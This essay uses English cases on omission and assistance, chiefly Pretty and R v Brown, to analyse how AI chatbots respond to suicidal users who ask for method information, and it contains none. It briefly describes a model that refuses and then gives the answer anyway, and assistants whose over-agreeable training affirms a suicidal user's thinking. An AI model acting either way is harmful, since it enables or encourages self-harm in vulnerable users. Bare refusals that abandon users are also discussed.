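# Omission and assistance in Pretty and R v Brown as a guide to when a language model should withhold self-harm information

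## What does it mean for a person, or a language model, to help or merely decline?

Under English law, an adult with the mental capacity to decide may refuse treatment that would keep them alive, and a person who attempts suicide commits no crime. But encouraging or assisting another person's suicide is a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Courts and philosophers have mostly argued about this difference in cases involving doctors, relatives and people with terminal illnesses. The issue now also arises with conversational AI, because people tell chatbots that they want to die, and some then ask how to do it.

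Readers who are thinking about suicide can call Samaritans free at any hour on 116 123 in the UK, or call or text the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline on 988 in the US.

### One conversation and four responses

Suppose an adult has been talking with an AI assistant late at night about trouble sleeping. The user writes that they want to die, and in the next message asks for *method information*, meaning details that would make an attempt at suicide or self-harm easier, more likely to succeed or more severe. (*Self-harm* covers any deliberate injury to oneself, with or without a wish to die.) The assistant knows very little beyond what the user has typed. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, note that previous attempts and self-injury are the most reliable signs of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to that history.

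An *assistant* is a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) that a company has deployed in a product for the public. It may also carry out tasks such as searching the web or sending messages. The *provider* is the company that trains, configures or offers the assistant, and an assistant can have more than one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers both its own ChatGPT and products that other businesses build on the same models, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. In *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for Anthropic's model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith call those businesses "operators" and distinguish them from the users who type the messages.

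Conversations like the one above are a tiny share of the total but involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate might change materially.

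Four responses are open, and each has a counterpart in what a friend might do on hearing the same two sentences.

| Response | What happens | The friend |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the information | The reply contains method information | Explains how |
| Bare refusal | The reply declines the request and offers nothing else, or only a crisis-line number | Says no and walks away |
| Supportive withholding | The reply leaves out method information, but the assistant stays in the conversation, asks about safety and points to help | Says no and stays |
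| Outside step | Someone beyond the conversation learns of the danger | Calls for help |

If a language model adds a warning or a helpline number to information about self-harm methods, the user still receives that information. The *Model Spec* gives a similar example in which a user says they plan to build a bomb and asks for a calculation. The model refuses, then gives the answer anyway as general geometry, and OpenAI marks this reply as a violation.

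One of the replies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected from leading chatbots in early 2026 was a bare refusal, consisting of a sentence declining to deal with self-harm and a link to the International Association for Suicide Prevention. OpenAI rules out something similar. In one of its examples of a bad reply to a suicidal user, the assistant begins by saying it is not a therapist and then gives a lifeline number. In another, the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject.

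OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to comply when a user writes about wanting to hurt themselves, but to acknowledge their feelings and steer them towards help. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a good reply in more detail, drawing on a 2025 study in which Santos and colleagues tested six models against a checklist by four licensed mental-health professionals. Under that checklist, a good reply explicitly acknowledges the risk, expresses concern, encourages the user to seek help, names a specific resource and invites the user to keep talking. A refusal that adds only a phone number does one or perhaps two of these things.

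The friend who stays needs no clinical training either. Crisis hotlines have a scheme called QPR ("question, persuade, refer") that members of the public can learn. They ask directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots might do this instead of standing in for an emergency service. OpenAI's sample reply to a request for methods ends with an offer to listen but doesn't ask directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves. Supportive withholding includes asking about safety, so it requires slightly more than the sample provides.

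A friend can call for outside help directly, whereas with a chatbot the provider's systems and staff may do most of the work of arranging it, and the assistant must still reply to the user in the meantime. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that began to roll out in May 2026. An adult user may nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI tries to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason but no transcript.

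A few months earlier, Saltz and Leibowicz had known of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Another reason to hesitate is that some people avoid helplines for fear of involuntary hospitalisation, and a police visit can be dangerous for members of some minority groups. A user who has chosen a contact in advance has at least agreed to the call, whereas most people in crisis have not agreed to it when a friend rings for help.

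Some providers supplement the model's reply without telling anyone else about the conversation. Anthropic, for example, runs a small separate model over conversations on Claude.ai to identify when a user may need professional support, and directs the user to that support.

### Act, omission, assistance, intent

Criminal law would classify what each of the four friends does as an *act* or an *omission*, which is a failure to do something. English criminal law punishes an omission only where the person had a *duty to act*, meaning a legal obligation to prevent the harm. Such a duty can arise from a relationship, from a responsibility the person has assumed or from a danger they have created. In the textbook example of a child drowning in shallow water, a parent who stands by may commit a serious crime, but a passing stranger who does the same ordinarily commits none.

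Clinicians are closer to the parent. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that mental-health practitioners take on a duty of care, with enforceable rules about when and how to step in, and that AI systems have no equivalent. Their observation is about professional practice, so it leaves open whether the law might place a duty on a provider.

*Assistance* ordinarily means conduct that helps another person do something. Under section 2 of the *Suicide Act 1961*, a person commits an offence if they do an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" another person's suicide or attempted suicide and intend it to do so. The offence doesn't require that a suicide or attempt follow, or that the accused had a particular person in mind, so it can apply to material published to the general public.

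*Encouragement* is conduct that strengthens another person's resolve. It includes threats and pressure, according to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) policy for prosecutors, *Suicide* (2010). Under the same policy, an act through a website counts the same as any other act, and a person who only explains the law on assisting suicide commits no offence. Someone who arranges for another person to assist is also liable. Ending a person's life at their request falls outside the offence because it is murder or manslaughter.

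*Intent* means the purpose behind an act, and the prosecution has to prove it. A librarian who fetches a book for a stranger may unknowingly help with a suicide, but commits no offence because that was not the librarian's purpose.

Under these definitions, a friend who explains how, intending to help, meets both requirements of the 1961 Act. A friend who walks away has done nothing capable of assisting and, without a duty to act, commits no offence, even if others may disapprove. Staying with the person or calling for help is not an offence either.

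Words can also do harm without containing any method information. Suppose the friend refuses to explain anything but agrees, warmly and at length, that life will not improve. That comes closer to encouragement than to declining, and it may be a crime if the friend means to strengthen the other's resolve. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how training assistants on human ratings favours agreeable replies, so that an over-friendly model may affirm a suicidal user's thinking. A check for method information alone would miss such a reply.

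It is also hard to say whether anything in a language model corresponds to intent, and the provider's purposes are a separate question. We can still use the terms "omission" and "assistance" to describe what a reply does for the user, even where they don't settle who is to blame.

### Two meanings of "declining to act"

"Declining to act" can mean withholding information that would help with the harm, or leaving the person alone with the problem. A friend who answers "I won't tell you that, but I'm not going anywhere" does only the first. A bare refusal does both, which is probably why people easily confuse the two.

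The law of omissions treats withholding method information differently from leaving a suicidal person. A friend who withholds the information omits to assist a suicide, and no duty to prevent harm could require the friend to provide it. A friend who leaves omits to prevent a death, which can be a crime if the friend has a duty to act. Declining is therefore lawful when it means withholding the information, but abandoning the person is lawful only where no such duty exists.

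Confusing what a user asks for with what the user needs leads to two opposite mistakes. A provider may settle for bare refusal, reasoning that an assistant that gives nothing away has done nothing wrong. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis, when there was a chance to help, may itself be a harm. Askell and Carlsmith hold more generally that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". They worry that a model under a fixed rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even where this does not serve the person, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They offer this as an untested conjecture about training, but the same pattern is familiar in people. The opposite mistake is to recognise correctly that the user needs help, and then answer the question as if the answer were the help they needed.

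OpenAI has separate rules for withholding self-harm information and for supporting the user, and they differ in force. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a "root" rule, which neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override. This rule also includes telling users that they are not alone and that help exists. Users and businesses may explicitly override most of the other guidance on supporting people in distress, including the instruction never to change or quit the conversation. On the face of it, a business could therefore configure an assistant that withholds self-harm information and offers little support, but not one that supplies the information. OpenAI has revised the document twice since October 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to these provisions for adults.

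English law distinguishes assisting a suicide from not assisting one. A language model that merely refuses a request and one that withholds method information while offering support both fall on the side of not assisting, though the two responses are very different for the user. Can this distinction still be used to decide when a deployed assistant should withhold method information and when it should offer support, and where does the comparison between a person's act and a model's output fail? Discussions of that question often cite *Pretty* and *R v Brown* together, as though both supported the same point. In *Pretty*, a terminally ill woman sought an assurance that her husband would not be prosecuted for helping her to die, and the courts distinguished refusing treatment, which the law permits, from obtaining help with suicide, which it does not. In *Brown*, the House of Lords considered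 whether a person's consent excuses someone else who injures them, and decided nothing about omissions.

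## What did the courts decide in Pretty and in Brown?

### What Diane Pretty asked for

Diane Pretty was 42 when the House of Lords decided *Pretty v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2001). Doctors had diagnosed her two years earlier with motor neurone disease, which progressively destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. She was paralysed from the neck down, could hardly speak and had only months to live. Her mind was unaffected, and she instructed her own lawyers. She was frightened of the final stages of the disease and wanted to die before she reached them, but she could no longer attempt suicide without help.

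Mrs Pretty's husband was willing to help her if he could be sure he would not be prosecuted. A prosecution for assisting a suicide requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS, so in July 2001 her solicitor asked the Director to promise to withhold it. The Director refused, saying that holders of the office did not grant immunity for future crimes, however exceptional the circumstances. A lower court upheld the refusal in October, and the five law lords unanimously dismissed her appeal on 29 November.

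Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, thought that the Director had no power to promise not to prosecute Mr Pretty, and that it would have been very wrong to do so even if he had. The Director had received no information about how Mr Pretty would help, no doctor was going to supervise, and he had no means of checking what the lawyers had written. An assistant that receives a request from a stranger usually has even less information, although it is not being asked to suspend the criminal law.

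### Paragraph 9

Mrs Pretty's counsel accepted that she had no case under ordinary English law. She relied instead on the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 had made enforceable in British courts. The outcome therefore did not depend on what Lord Bingham said about English law in paragraph 9 of his speech in the House of Lords. He said there that her argument was inconsistent with two principles "deeply embedded in English law", but acknowledged that neither bound the European Court of Human Rights. Even so, this brief passage is the best source in either case for distinguishing declining from assisting.

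The law distinguishes between ending one's own life alone and ending it with a third party's help. Suicide has not been a crime since 1961, but helping someone else do it still is. Lord Bingham explained the distinction by drawing on Lord Justice Hoffmann's judgment in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland*, the 1993 case about withdrawing treatment from a permanently unconscious patient. Hoffmann held that the sanctity of life forbids an outsider from violating it, even with the person's consent. The law therefore treats two equally voluntary deaths differently if a second person took part in one of them.

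Later in the same speech, Lord Bingham said that abolishing the crime of suicide "conferred no right on anyone" to commit it, and that the policy of the law remained against suicide. Parliament abolished the crime because it did not seem to deter anyone, stigmatised innocent families and led to the prosecution of patients who were recovering in hospital from an attempt. Lord Hope pointed out that if there were a right to commit suicide, the state could hardly step in to stop someone, or give medical help to a person who had made an attempt. He saw the 1961 reform as broadly a life-saving measure, since people who no longer feared prosecution would be easier to reach. A user who tells an assistant that suicide is legal is therefore correct, but this gives the user no claim to anyone's help and doesn't oblige anyone to stand aside.

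Lord Bingham's other principle is that stopping treatment that saves or prolongs life differs from taking action that has no medical, therapeutic or palliative justification and is "intended solely to terminate life". He quoted Lord Donaldson in *In re J*, a case about treating a sick child. Lord Donaldson said that doctors may choose a course that makes death more likely as a side effect, and may relieve pain in a way that hastens death, but may never treat a patient with the primary purpose of causing death.

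In Lord Bingham's wording, an action is forbidden because of the combination of its purpose and its lack of any medical justification. People often summarise this as a distinction between acts and omissions, which leaves out purpose and justification. Relieving pain is an act, but it is lawful even when the doctor foresees that it will shorten the patient's life. Anyone applying the principle outside medicine would have to ask what the conduct was for, as well as whether there was an act.

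Refusing treatment rests on a further rule, which Lord Steyn stated separately, that nobody can compel a competent patient to undergo treatment, even to save their life. A patient who refuses treatment is telling other people to leave their body alone, whereas Mrs Pretty wanted somebody to act. This difference made her case so hard to bear for those who sympathised with her, because a patient who depended on a ventilator could have insisted that doctors remove it, but she could not have brought about the death she wanted by refusing treatment.

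The distinction between assisting a suicide and killing was also a fine one. Lord Steyn said that a doctor who carries out the final act at a patient's request commits murder, while one who provides the means and leaves the final act to the patient assists a suicide. Mrs Pretty's lawyers insisted that she would perform the final act herself. She could do so little physically that Lord Hope doubted anyone could tell, without a detailed account of the plan, whether it would be assisted suicide or murder.

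Paragraph 9 applies to only one of the four friends in the earlier example, the one who explains a method, because that friend is a third party giving help. Both of Lord Bingham's principles restrict what a second person may do to bring about a death, and neither covers what that person must do to prevent one. So the paragraph doesn't distinguish the friend who says no and leaves from the friend who says no and stays. A provider that cited *Pretty* to defend bare refusal would be relying on a case in which the court did not consider whether refusal alone is enough.

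### The Convention arguments

Mrs Pretty relied on five articles of the Convention. She argued that the right to life in Article 2 includes a right to choose whether to go on living. The House of Lords answered that an article written to protect life cannot confer a right to die. Under Article 3, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment, she argued that the state was condemning her to a degrading death, and Lord Bingham replied that her suffering came from the disease. She invoked freedom of belief under Article 9, but believing in assisted suicide does not entitle a person to act on that belief. She also argued that the law discriminated against disabled people, contrary to Article 14, because others could end their lives without help. Lord Bingham thought this was mistaken, since the law gave nobody a right to suicide.

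Mrs Pretty's strongest ground was Article 8, which protects private and family life. Lord Bingham read it as protecting people's autonomy while they live their lives, but not a choice to stop living, and Lord Steyn agreed. Lord Hope, however, thought that the way a person spends her last moments is part of living, so Mrs Pretty's private life was involved, but he would not infer a duty on the state to let someone help her die.

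The law lords considered the ban justified even if Article 8 did apply, because it protects vulnerable people. Counsel replied that Mrs Pretty was not vulnerable, because she was a competent adult who had made up her own mind under no pressure. Lord Bingham called this argument beguiling and quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that "Laws are not made for particular cases but for men in general." He imagined an elderly person who, under no pressure, chose to die early to stop being a burden. Lord Hope accepted that Mrs Pretty could withstand pressure but thought that if the Director made an exception for her, others less able to withstand it would ask for the same, and the Director would have no way to tell them apart.

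The best answer to this reasoning is Justice McLachlin's dissent in *Rodriguez*, a 1993 Canadian case with very similar facts. She argued that it was unjust to deny Sue Rodriguez a choice open to others merely because other people might, at some other time, be killed without truly consenting. The court ruled against Rodriguez by five votes to four. In *Carter*, in 2015, the Canadian Supreme Court unanimously struck down the same ban, partly because it now believed that doctors could assess vulnerability case by case. Whether a general rule should bind the exceptional person depends a good deal on whether anyone can reliably identify that person, and in 2001 the law lords thought that nobody could.

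Mrs Pretty then took her case to the European Court of Human Rights, where seven judges unanimously found no violation of any of the five articles (*Pretty v. the United Kingdom*, 2002). On Article 8, however, they reasoned differently from Lord Bingham. They treated personal autonomy as an important principle behind the article, and observed that people may choose to do things that endanger themselves. They also noted that a patient may refuse treatment even when death will follow, and that forcing treatment on a competent adult would interfere with their physical integrity. The law prevented Mrs Pretty from avoiding what she regarded as an undignified and distressing end, and the judges were "not prepared to exclude" that this interfered with her private life.

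The state therefore had to justify the ban, and the Strasbourg judges held that it had. They reasoned that states may use the criminal law to protect life, and that public safety weighs more heavily against autonomy when the harm is more serious. They found that a ban without exceptions was not disproportionate, partly because officials could apply it leniently after the event. The Director could decline to prosecute, and a court could pass a light sentence. Mrs Pretty died in a hospice in May 2002, less than two weeks after the judgment.

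### Brown and the limits of consent

*Brown* began when police investigating other matters found video recordings of a group of men engaged in sadomasochistic sex. Over several years, the men had met in private and deliberately injured one another with consent, using code words to signal when the pain was too much. None of those injured had complained to the police or suffered permanent injury. Prosecutors charged the men under the Offences against the Person Act 1861 with assault occasioning actual bodily harm and, in some cases, unlawful wounding. The men pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence. Five of them appealed, and the House of Lords ruled against them by three votes to two in *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993).

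Everyone in the case agreed that consent is a defence to common assault, which need not involve any injury, and nearly everyone agreed that it is no defence to inflicting really serious harm. They disagreed about the harms in between, actual bodily harm and wounding. Actual bodily harm is any hurt or injury that interferes with a person's health or comfort, if it is more than "transient and trifling". In law, a wound is any break through the full thickness of the skin, even a small one.

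The three law lords in the majority, Lords Templeman, Jauncey and Lowry, set the limit of consent at the bottom of this region. Above common assault, consent does not excuse the person who inflicts the injury unless the activity falls within a recognised exception, such as surgery, tattooing or organised sport. They relied on earlier decisions about prize-fights, a beating for sexual pleasure and a fist fight in the street. In the street fight case, the Court of Appeal had held that people should not cause each other actual bodily harm "for no good reason". Lord Templeman also made the practical point that the participants could not predict how badly someone would be hurt, and Lord Lowry thought it easier to distinguish some injury from none than to grade injuries by severity.

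The majority in Brown then refused to make sadomasochism a new exception. Lord Templeman regarded the encounters as "unpredictably dangerous" and doubted the quality of the consent, because some of those injured were young and drink and drugs had played a part. Lord Jauncey attributed the absence of serious injury to luck. He thought the court had to consider potential as well as actual harm, including what might happen among people less careful than these men, and that it was for Parliament to declare such activities harmless.

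The speeches also contain much moral condemnation. Lord Templeman called pleasure derived from inflicting pain "an evil thing", and Lord Lowry said that homosexual sadomasochism could not be regarded as conducive to family life or the welfare of society. It is hard to know how much this contributed to the result. The argument about risk does not depend on it, but risk alone does not explain why the majority accepted boxing, in which each fighter tries to hurt the other.

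In his dissent in Brown, Lord Mustill said he had hoped to rank injuries on a scale from a trifling touch to killing, find the point at which consent ceases to matter, and then deal with the exceptions. He gave up because almost every case turned out to be an exception. Surgery causes far more injury than a person could normally consent to, so he put proper medical treatment in a category of its own. In his view, professional boxing was lawful simply because society chose to tolerate it. Since earlier cases supplied no general theory, he thought the judges were making a choice of policy. He considered an Act directed at violence the wrong law to apply to private sexual conduct, and found that the prosecution had shown no public interest strong enough to make these acts criminal. Lord Slynn, the other dissenter, would have let adults consent to injuries short of serious harm and left it to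 Parliament to forbid more.

The two sides therefore started from opposite presumptions. Lord Lowry said that the men were asking the court to relax an existing prohibition, so they had to give a good reason. Lord Mustill thought the state had to give a good reason for punishing what consenting adults did in private. Both sides said that Parliament could settle the matter, but they disagreed about what the law should be until it did.

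Three of the men took their case to Strasbourg, where they lost unanimously in *Laskey, Jaggard and Brown v United Kingdom* (1997). The judges questioned whether activities that involved so many people, with recruitment and filming, belonged wholly to private life. But the government had not disputed the point, so they assumed that Article 8 applied and asked whether the interference was justified. They held that a state may use the criminal law to regulate the infliction of physical harm, in a sexual setting or any other, and that it is primarily for each state to decide how much harm to tolerate between consenting people. Because protecting health was a sufficient reason for the convictions, the court did not decide whether protecting morals would also have been enough.

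The judges in *Brown* did not distinguish between omission and assistance. The appeals concerned injuries that one man had deliberately inflicted on another, so the court did not have to decide whether a failure to act could be a crime or when a person begins to help. Lord Templeman mentioned assisted suicide in one sentence, in reply to the argument that people may do as they please with their own bodies. He said that the men had not injured themselves but had injured "willing victims", and that a person who assists a suicide is guilty of murder or manslaughter even though suicide is no longer a crime. This misstated the law, because Parliament had made assisting suicide a separate offence in 1961, and it would be unwise to rely on the remark.

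### The connection between the cases

The House of Lords referred to the *Brown* litigation three times in *Pretty*. In paragraph 18, Lord Bingham recorded the Home Secretary's submission that if a state may criminalise consensual injury, as the Strasbourg court had held in *Laskey*, it must have an even stronger justification for criminalising consensual killing or assisted suicide. This was a party's argument, so citing the paragraph as a ruling would be a mistake. In paragraph 36, Lord Bingham himself cited *Laskey* to support the statement that the criminal law "does not ordinarily distinguish between willing victims and others". He was answering the complaint of discrimination, and added that a law which punished people who assisted the suicide of vulnerable people, but excused those who assisted anyone else, could not be administered fairly.

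The third reference is to *Brown* itself. In paragraph 110, Lord Hobhouse said that a person's consent to their own death is no defence for someone who intentionally causes it, and compared this with *Brown*, where consent was no defence to unlawful wounding. In the next paragraph, without citing *Brown*, he made a different point, that the involvement of a second person puts conduct in a different category from what the deceased did alone.

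Consent connects the two cases. In both, the person at risk wanted what happened or was going to happen, and the courts held that this did not excuse the other person. English law gives refusal much more force than consent, which helps explain why refusing treatment is different. In *Brown*, Lord Mustill quoted the old principle that "every person's body is inviolate", so even a slight touch may be unlawful without permission. A competent patient's refusal is decisive because treating them anyway would violate their body. Permission makes ordinary contact lawful and is part of what makes surgery lawful, but it does not license every injury and never licenses killing.

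A user might ask for method information and add that they are an adult, have thought it through and take full responsibility. Even if all of this is true, *Pretty* implies that a human helper could not rely on it as a defence to assisting suicide, and *Brown* implies that someone who injured the user usually could not either. But the defendants in *Brown* inflicted the injuries themselves, while an assistant that supplies text injures nobody directly. *Brown* therefore weakens the user's consent as an excuse for supplying the information, but does not show that supplying it is wrong.

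### What has happened since

The House of Lords departed from *Pretty* on Article 8 in *R (Purdy) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2009). Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, expected that she would one day want to travel to a country where assisted suicide was lawful, and wanted to know whether her husband would be prosecuted for going with her. Mrs Pretty had sought immunity for her husband, but Ms Purdy asked only that the Director publish the factors for and against prosecution. In *Pretty* (2001), Lords Bingham, Steyn and Hope had all thought that a Director could publish such a policy, though none of them thought that a court could order it. In *Purdy*, the law lords unanimously adopted the Strasbourg view that Article 8 applied. A law that interferes with private life has to be predictable in its operation, so the Director had to publish a policy specific to this offence. The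 CPS published that policy in 2010, and assisting suicide remained a crime.

A more direct challenge, *R (Nicklinson) v Ministry of Justice* (2014), reached the Supreme Court, which had by then replaced the House of Lords. Tony Nicklinson had been almost completely paralysed by a stroke. He died in 2012, shortly after losing in the High Court, and his widow continued the case alongside another paralysed man, Paul Lamb. They asked for a declaration that the ban was incompatible with the Convention, which would have left the law in force but put pressure on Parliament to change it. The court refused by seven votes to two. The two dissenting justices would have made the declaration at once. Three others also thought the court had the power to make it, but preferred to let Parliament consider the matter first. The remaining four regarded the question as one for Parliament.

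Lord Neuberger, the president of the Supreme Court and one of the three who preferred to wait, also questioned the moral basis of the distinction about treatment in paragraph 9. He suggested that switching off another person's life support is arguably more drastic than enabling that person to perform the final act themselves. If so, the law punishes the less serious kind of involvement while permitting the more serious one. He didn't propose to change the legal distinction, and it still holds, but his doubts matter to anyone who uses it as a guide to what is right as well as what is lawful.

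*Brown* has fared better in the courts, despite the criticism it has attracted. In *R v BM* (2018), a tattooist with no medical qualifications had performed what amounted to surgery on three consenting customers for the sake of their appearance. He argued that the exception for tattooing and piercing should extend to him. The Court of Appeal saw no good reason, including the customers' autonomy, to exempt serious and irreversible procedures carried out by someone unqualified. It was also reluctant to add new exceptions case by case, which it thought Parliament was better suited to do.

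Parliament has since put into statute part of the rule that the law lords laid down in Brown by three votes to two. Under section 71 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, a person accused of inflicting actual bodily harm, a wound or grievous bodily harm cannot argue in defence that the victim consented to it for sexual gratification. There is a limited exception for sexually transmitted infections. Campaigners had sought the provision because men who killed or injured women were claiming that the women had agreed to "rough sex". The case law still applies to injuries inflicted for other reasons.

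The law on assisted dying has come closer to changing. The Commons rejected a bill in 2015 by 330 votes to 118. Ten years later it passed another, the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, by 314 votes to 291 (*Church Times*, *Assisted-dying Bill clears the Commons*, 2025). That bill ran out of time in the House of Lords in 2026 after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments. In *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, Macdonald (2026) reports accusations of a filibuster.

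The Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced an almost identical bill in June 2026. It would have let adults who were expected to die within six months ask for help to end their lives if two doctors and a panel of experts agreed. The Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. The Associated Press called the result somewhat surprising after the previous year's vote (*UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales*, 2026). Opponents feared that vulnerable people would come under pressure, which had also been the law lords' main concern in 2001. One MP, a cancer surgeon, told the Commons that his predictions of whether a patient had six months to live were wrong as often as they were right.

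Even that bill would not have given Mrs Pretty what she asked for. It proposed a supervised procedure for people whom doctors and a panel had assessed, whereas she wanted immunity for her husband, with no doctor involved. Lord Steyn had said in 2001 that any reform would need to be a regulated system of this kind. In *Comment*, Alexandra Mullock (2026), a professor of health law at the University of Manchester, described the debate as far from over. For now, assisting a suicide remains a crime in England and Wales, whether the person assisting is a doctor or a husband.

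## When does English law punish a failure to act?

English courts have considered what people must do to prevent a death mostly in manslaughter cases, where one person died while another who could have helped did nothing. The judges in *Pretty* and *Brown* did not have to decide this question. The courts start from the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger, even a child drowning in shallow water. In *R v Evans* (2009), the Court of Appeal remarked that the Good Samaritan "would have been disconcerted" by this rule.

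Lord Mustill, who dissented in *Brown*, had defended the rule a few weeks earlier in the House of Lords in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993). He thought it "too stern a morality" to hold people as responsible for letting a bad state of affairs continue as for bringing it about. Some academics disagree. *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission*, a journal article, argues that causing harm by omission is not automatically less reprehensible than causing it by an act, and proposes a reform that would let a court convict a stranger who walks past a drowning baby.

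A person is criminally liable for an omission only if they had a duty to act, and breaching that duty is not enough by itself. The usual charge is gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecution must prove that the defendant breached a duty owed to the victim, that the breach caused the death, and that the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. In *Evans*, the Court of Appeal held that the judge decides which facts would create a duty and the jury decides whether those facts have been proved.

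### Taking on someone's care

In *The Queen v. Instan* (1893), the Court for Crown Cases Reserved upheld Kate Instan's conviction for the manslaughter of her aunt. Instan lived with her aunt, who was 73 and paid for everything. In the last ten days of her life, the aunt had gangrene and could neither move nor call for help. Instan took in the food that tradesmen delivered, gave her aunt none of it and told nobody about her condition, although she talked to the neighbours. Lord Coleridge said that not every moral obligation is a legal duty, but that this one was, because the aunt could get food only through her niece. The trial judge had asked the jury whether Instan had implicitly undertaken either to look after her aunt or to tell people outside the house how helpless she was, so telling a neighbour might have been enough to avoid conviction.

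The modern case is *R v Stone and Dobinson*. John Stone's sister, who had anorexia and refused to eat, lodged with him and his partner, Gwendoline Dobinson. She became bedridden and died with infected sores. Dobinson had tried to wash her, and the couple had made ineffectual attempts to find a doctor. A jury convicted them of manslaughter in 1976. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Interactive key cases*, a set of student summaries, the Court of Appeal held that the jury could find that the couple had assumed a duty to care for her and so had to summon help. *Duties to Care*, a conference paper about the case, describes it as authoritative but controversial, partly because the defendants were themselves vulnerable and had learning difficulties.

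A person who does a little to help may therefore be worse off in law than one who does nothing. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 2 interactive key cases* summarises a case in which two men took drugs together and one showed signs of an overdose. The other tried to revive him, then left him outside in the cold and telephoned his mother to collect him. He had assumed a duty by trying to help, and breached it by leaving. Yet in another overdose case, which the Court of Appeal discussed in *Evans*, the judges quashed the conviction of a man called Johnson because he had made only "a desultory attempt to be of assistance". People in that position probably find it hard to know whether they have assumed a duty.

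A person who has assumed responsibility for someone who cannot look after themselves may not simply give it up. Lord Keith said in *Bland* that they must arrange for somebody else to take over. The Court of Appeal said in *Evans* that a duty might also arise where a person's offer of help had led the victim, or others, to depend on it. A friend who promises to sit up with a suicidal person could owe such a duty if the family goes home because of that promise.

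### Creating or worsening a danger

In *R v Miller* (1983), the defendant fell asleep in a squat with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock saw no reason to excuse a person who fails to take measures "within one's power to counteract a danger that one has oneself created". Miller was liable even though he had started the fire by accident, because he knew about it while he could still do something. He told the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with, but the duty Lord Diplock described included calling the fire brigade.

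*Evans* applied this reasoning to a death. Gemma Evans bought an illegal drug and gave some to her half-sister Carly Townsend, who was 16 and took it herself. Evans recognised the signs of an overdose because she had survived one. She and their mother were afraid of getting into trouble, so they put Carly to bed, watched her for a couple of hours, and then went to sleep in the same room. Carly was dead in the morning. A jury convicted both women of manslaughter, and Evans appealed.

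Carly's mother had a parent's duty, but the trial judge had told the jury that Evans did not have a duty just because she was Carly's half-sister. On these facts, Evans's efforts to look after Carly did not create one either. Evans's duty came from supplying the drug. The Court of Appeal dismissed her appeal, holding that a person who has "created or contributed to the creation of" a situation which they know, or ought to know, has become life-threatening will normally have to take reasonable steps to save the other person's life.

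Supplying the drug could not by itself have made Evans guilty of manslaughter. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a supplier never commits that offence when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies, because the law treats the adult's own decision as the cause of death. Evans was guilty because of what she failed to do afterwards. According to student guidance from Oxford University Press, it is unclear how much Carly's age mattered, and a person who knowingly takes a drug might be said to accept the risk. The guidance also suggests that both people could be responsible.

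The limits of *Kennedy* are now in doubt. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, who was 69, while wanting him dead for his money, and a jury convicted Field of murdering him. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that it stood even if Farquhar had willingly consumed what killed him. The judges compared Field to someone who encourages a weak swimmer into the water by promising a rescue they don't intend to attempt. A different panel of the Court of Appeal, in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), found the conviction unsafe. The swimmer relied on the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar's decision depended on expecting to be rescued. The court gave the prosecution permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, and mentioned recent homicide cases in which a suicide had followed long domestic abuse.

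Proving that an omission caused a death can also be difficult. Ceon Broughton supplied a drug to his girlfriend at a music festival and did not get her medical help when she became ill. The Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction in *R v Broughton* (2020), which is discussed in the case note *Causing death by failing to seek medical help* (2021). An expert had put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%, which did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that treatment would have saved her.

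Because of these exceptions, the friend who says no and walks away acts lawfully only if they have no duty to act. A friend who has promised to keep watch, or who has made the danger worse, may have to do more, such as ringing for help.

### Why switching off a machine can be an omission

Anthony Bland was 17 when the crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989 cut off oxygen to his brain. He survived in a persistent vegetative state, with no awareness and no prospect of recovery, and was fed through a tube. After more than three years, his doctors and parents wanted to stop treatment. Because stopping might have been a crime, the hospital trust asked the courts to declare in advance that it would be lawful, and all five law lords agreed.

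Lord Goff reasoned that stopping life support is no different from never starting it, since in both cases the doctor allows the patient to die of an existing condition. He accepted that removing a tube or flicking a switch looks like an act, but the doctor who does so is discontinuing their own treatment. An intruder who maliciously switched off the same machine would make the same movement, but would be interfering with treatment that the doctor is giving, and Lord Goff said this "cannot possibly be categorised as an omission".

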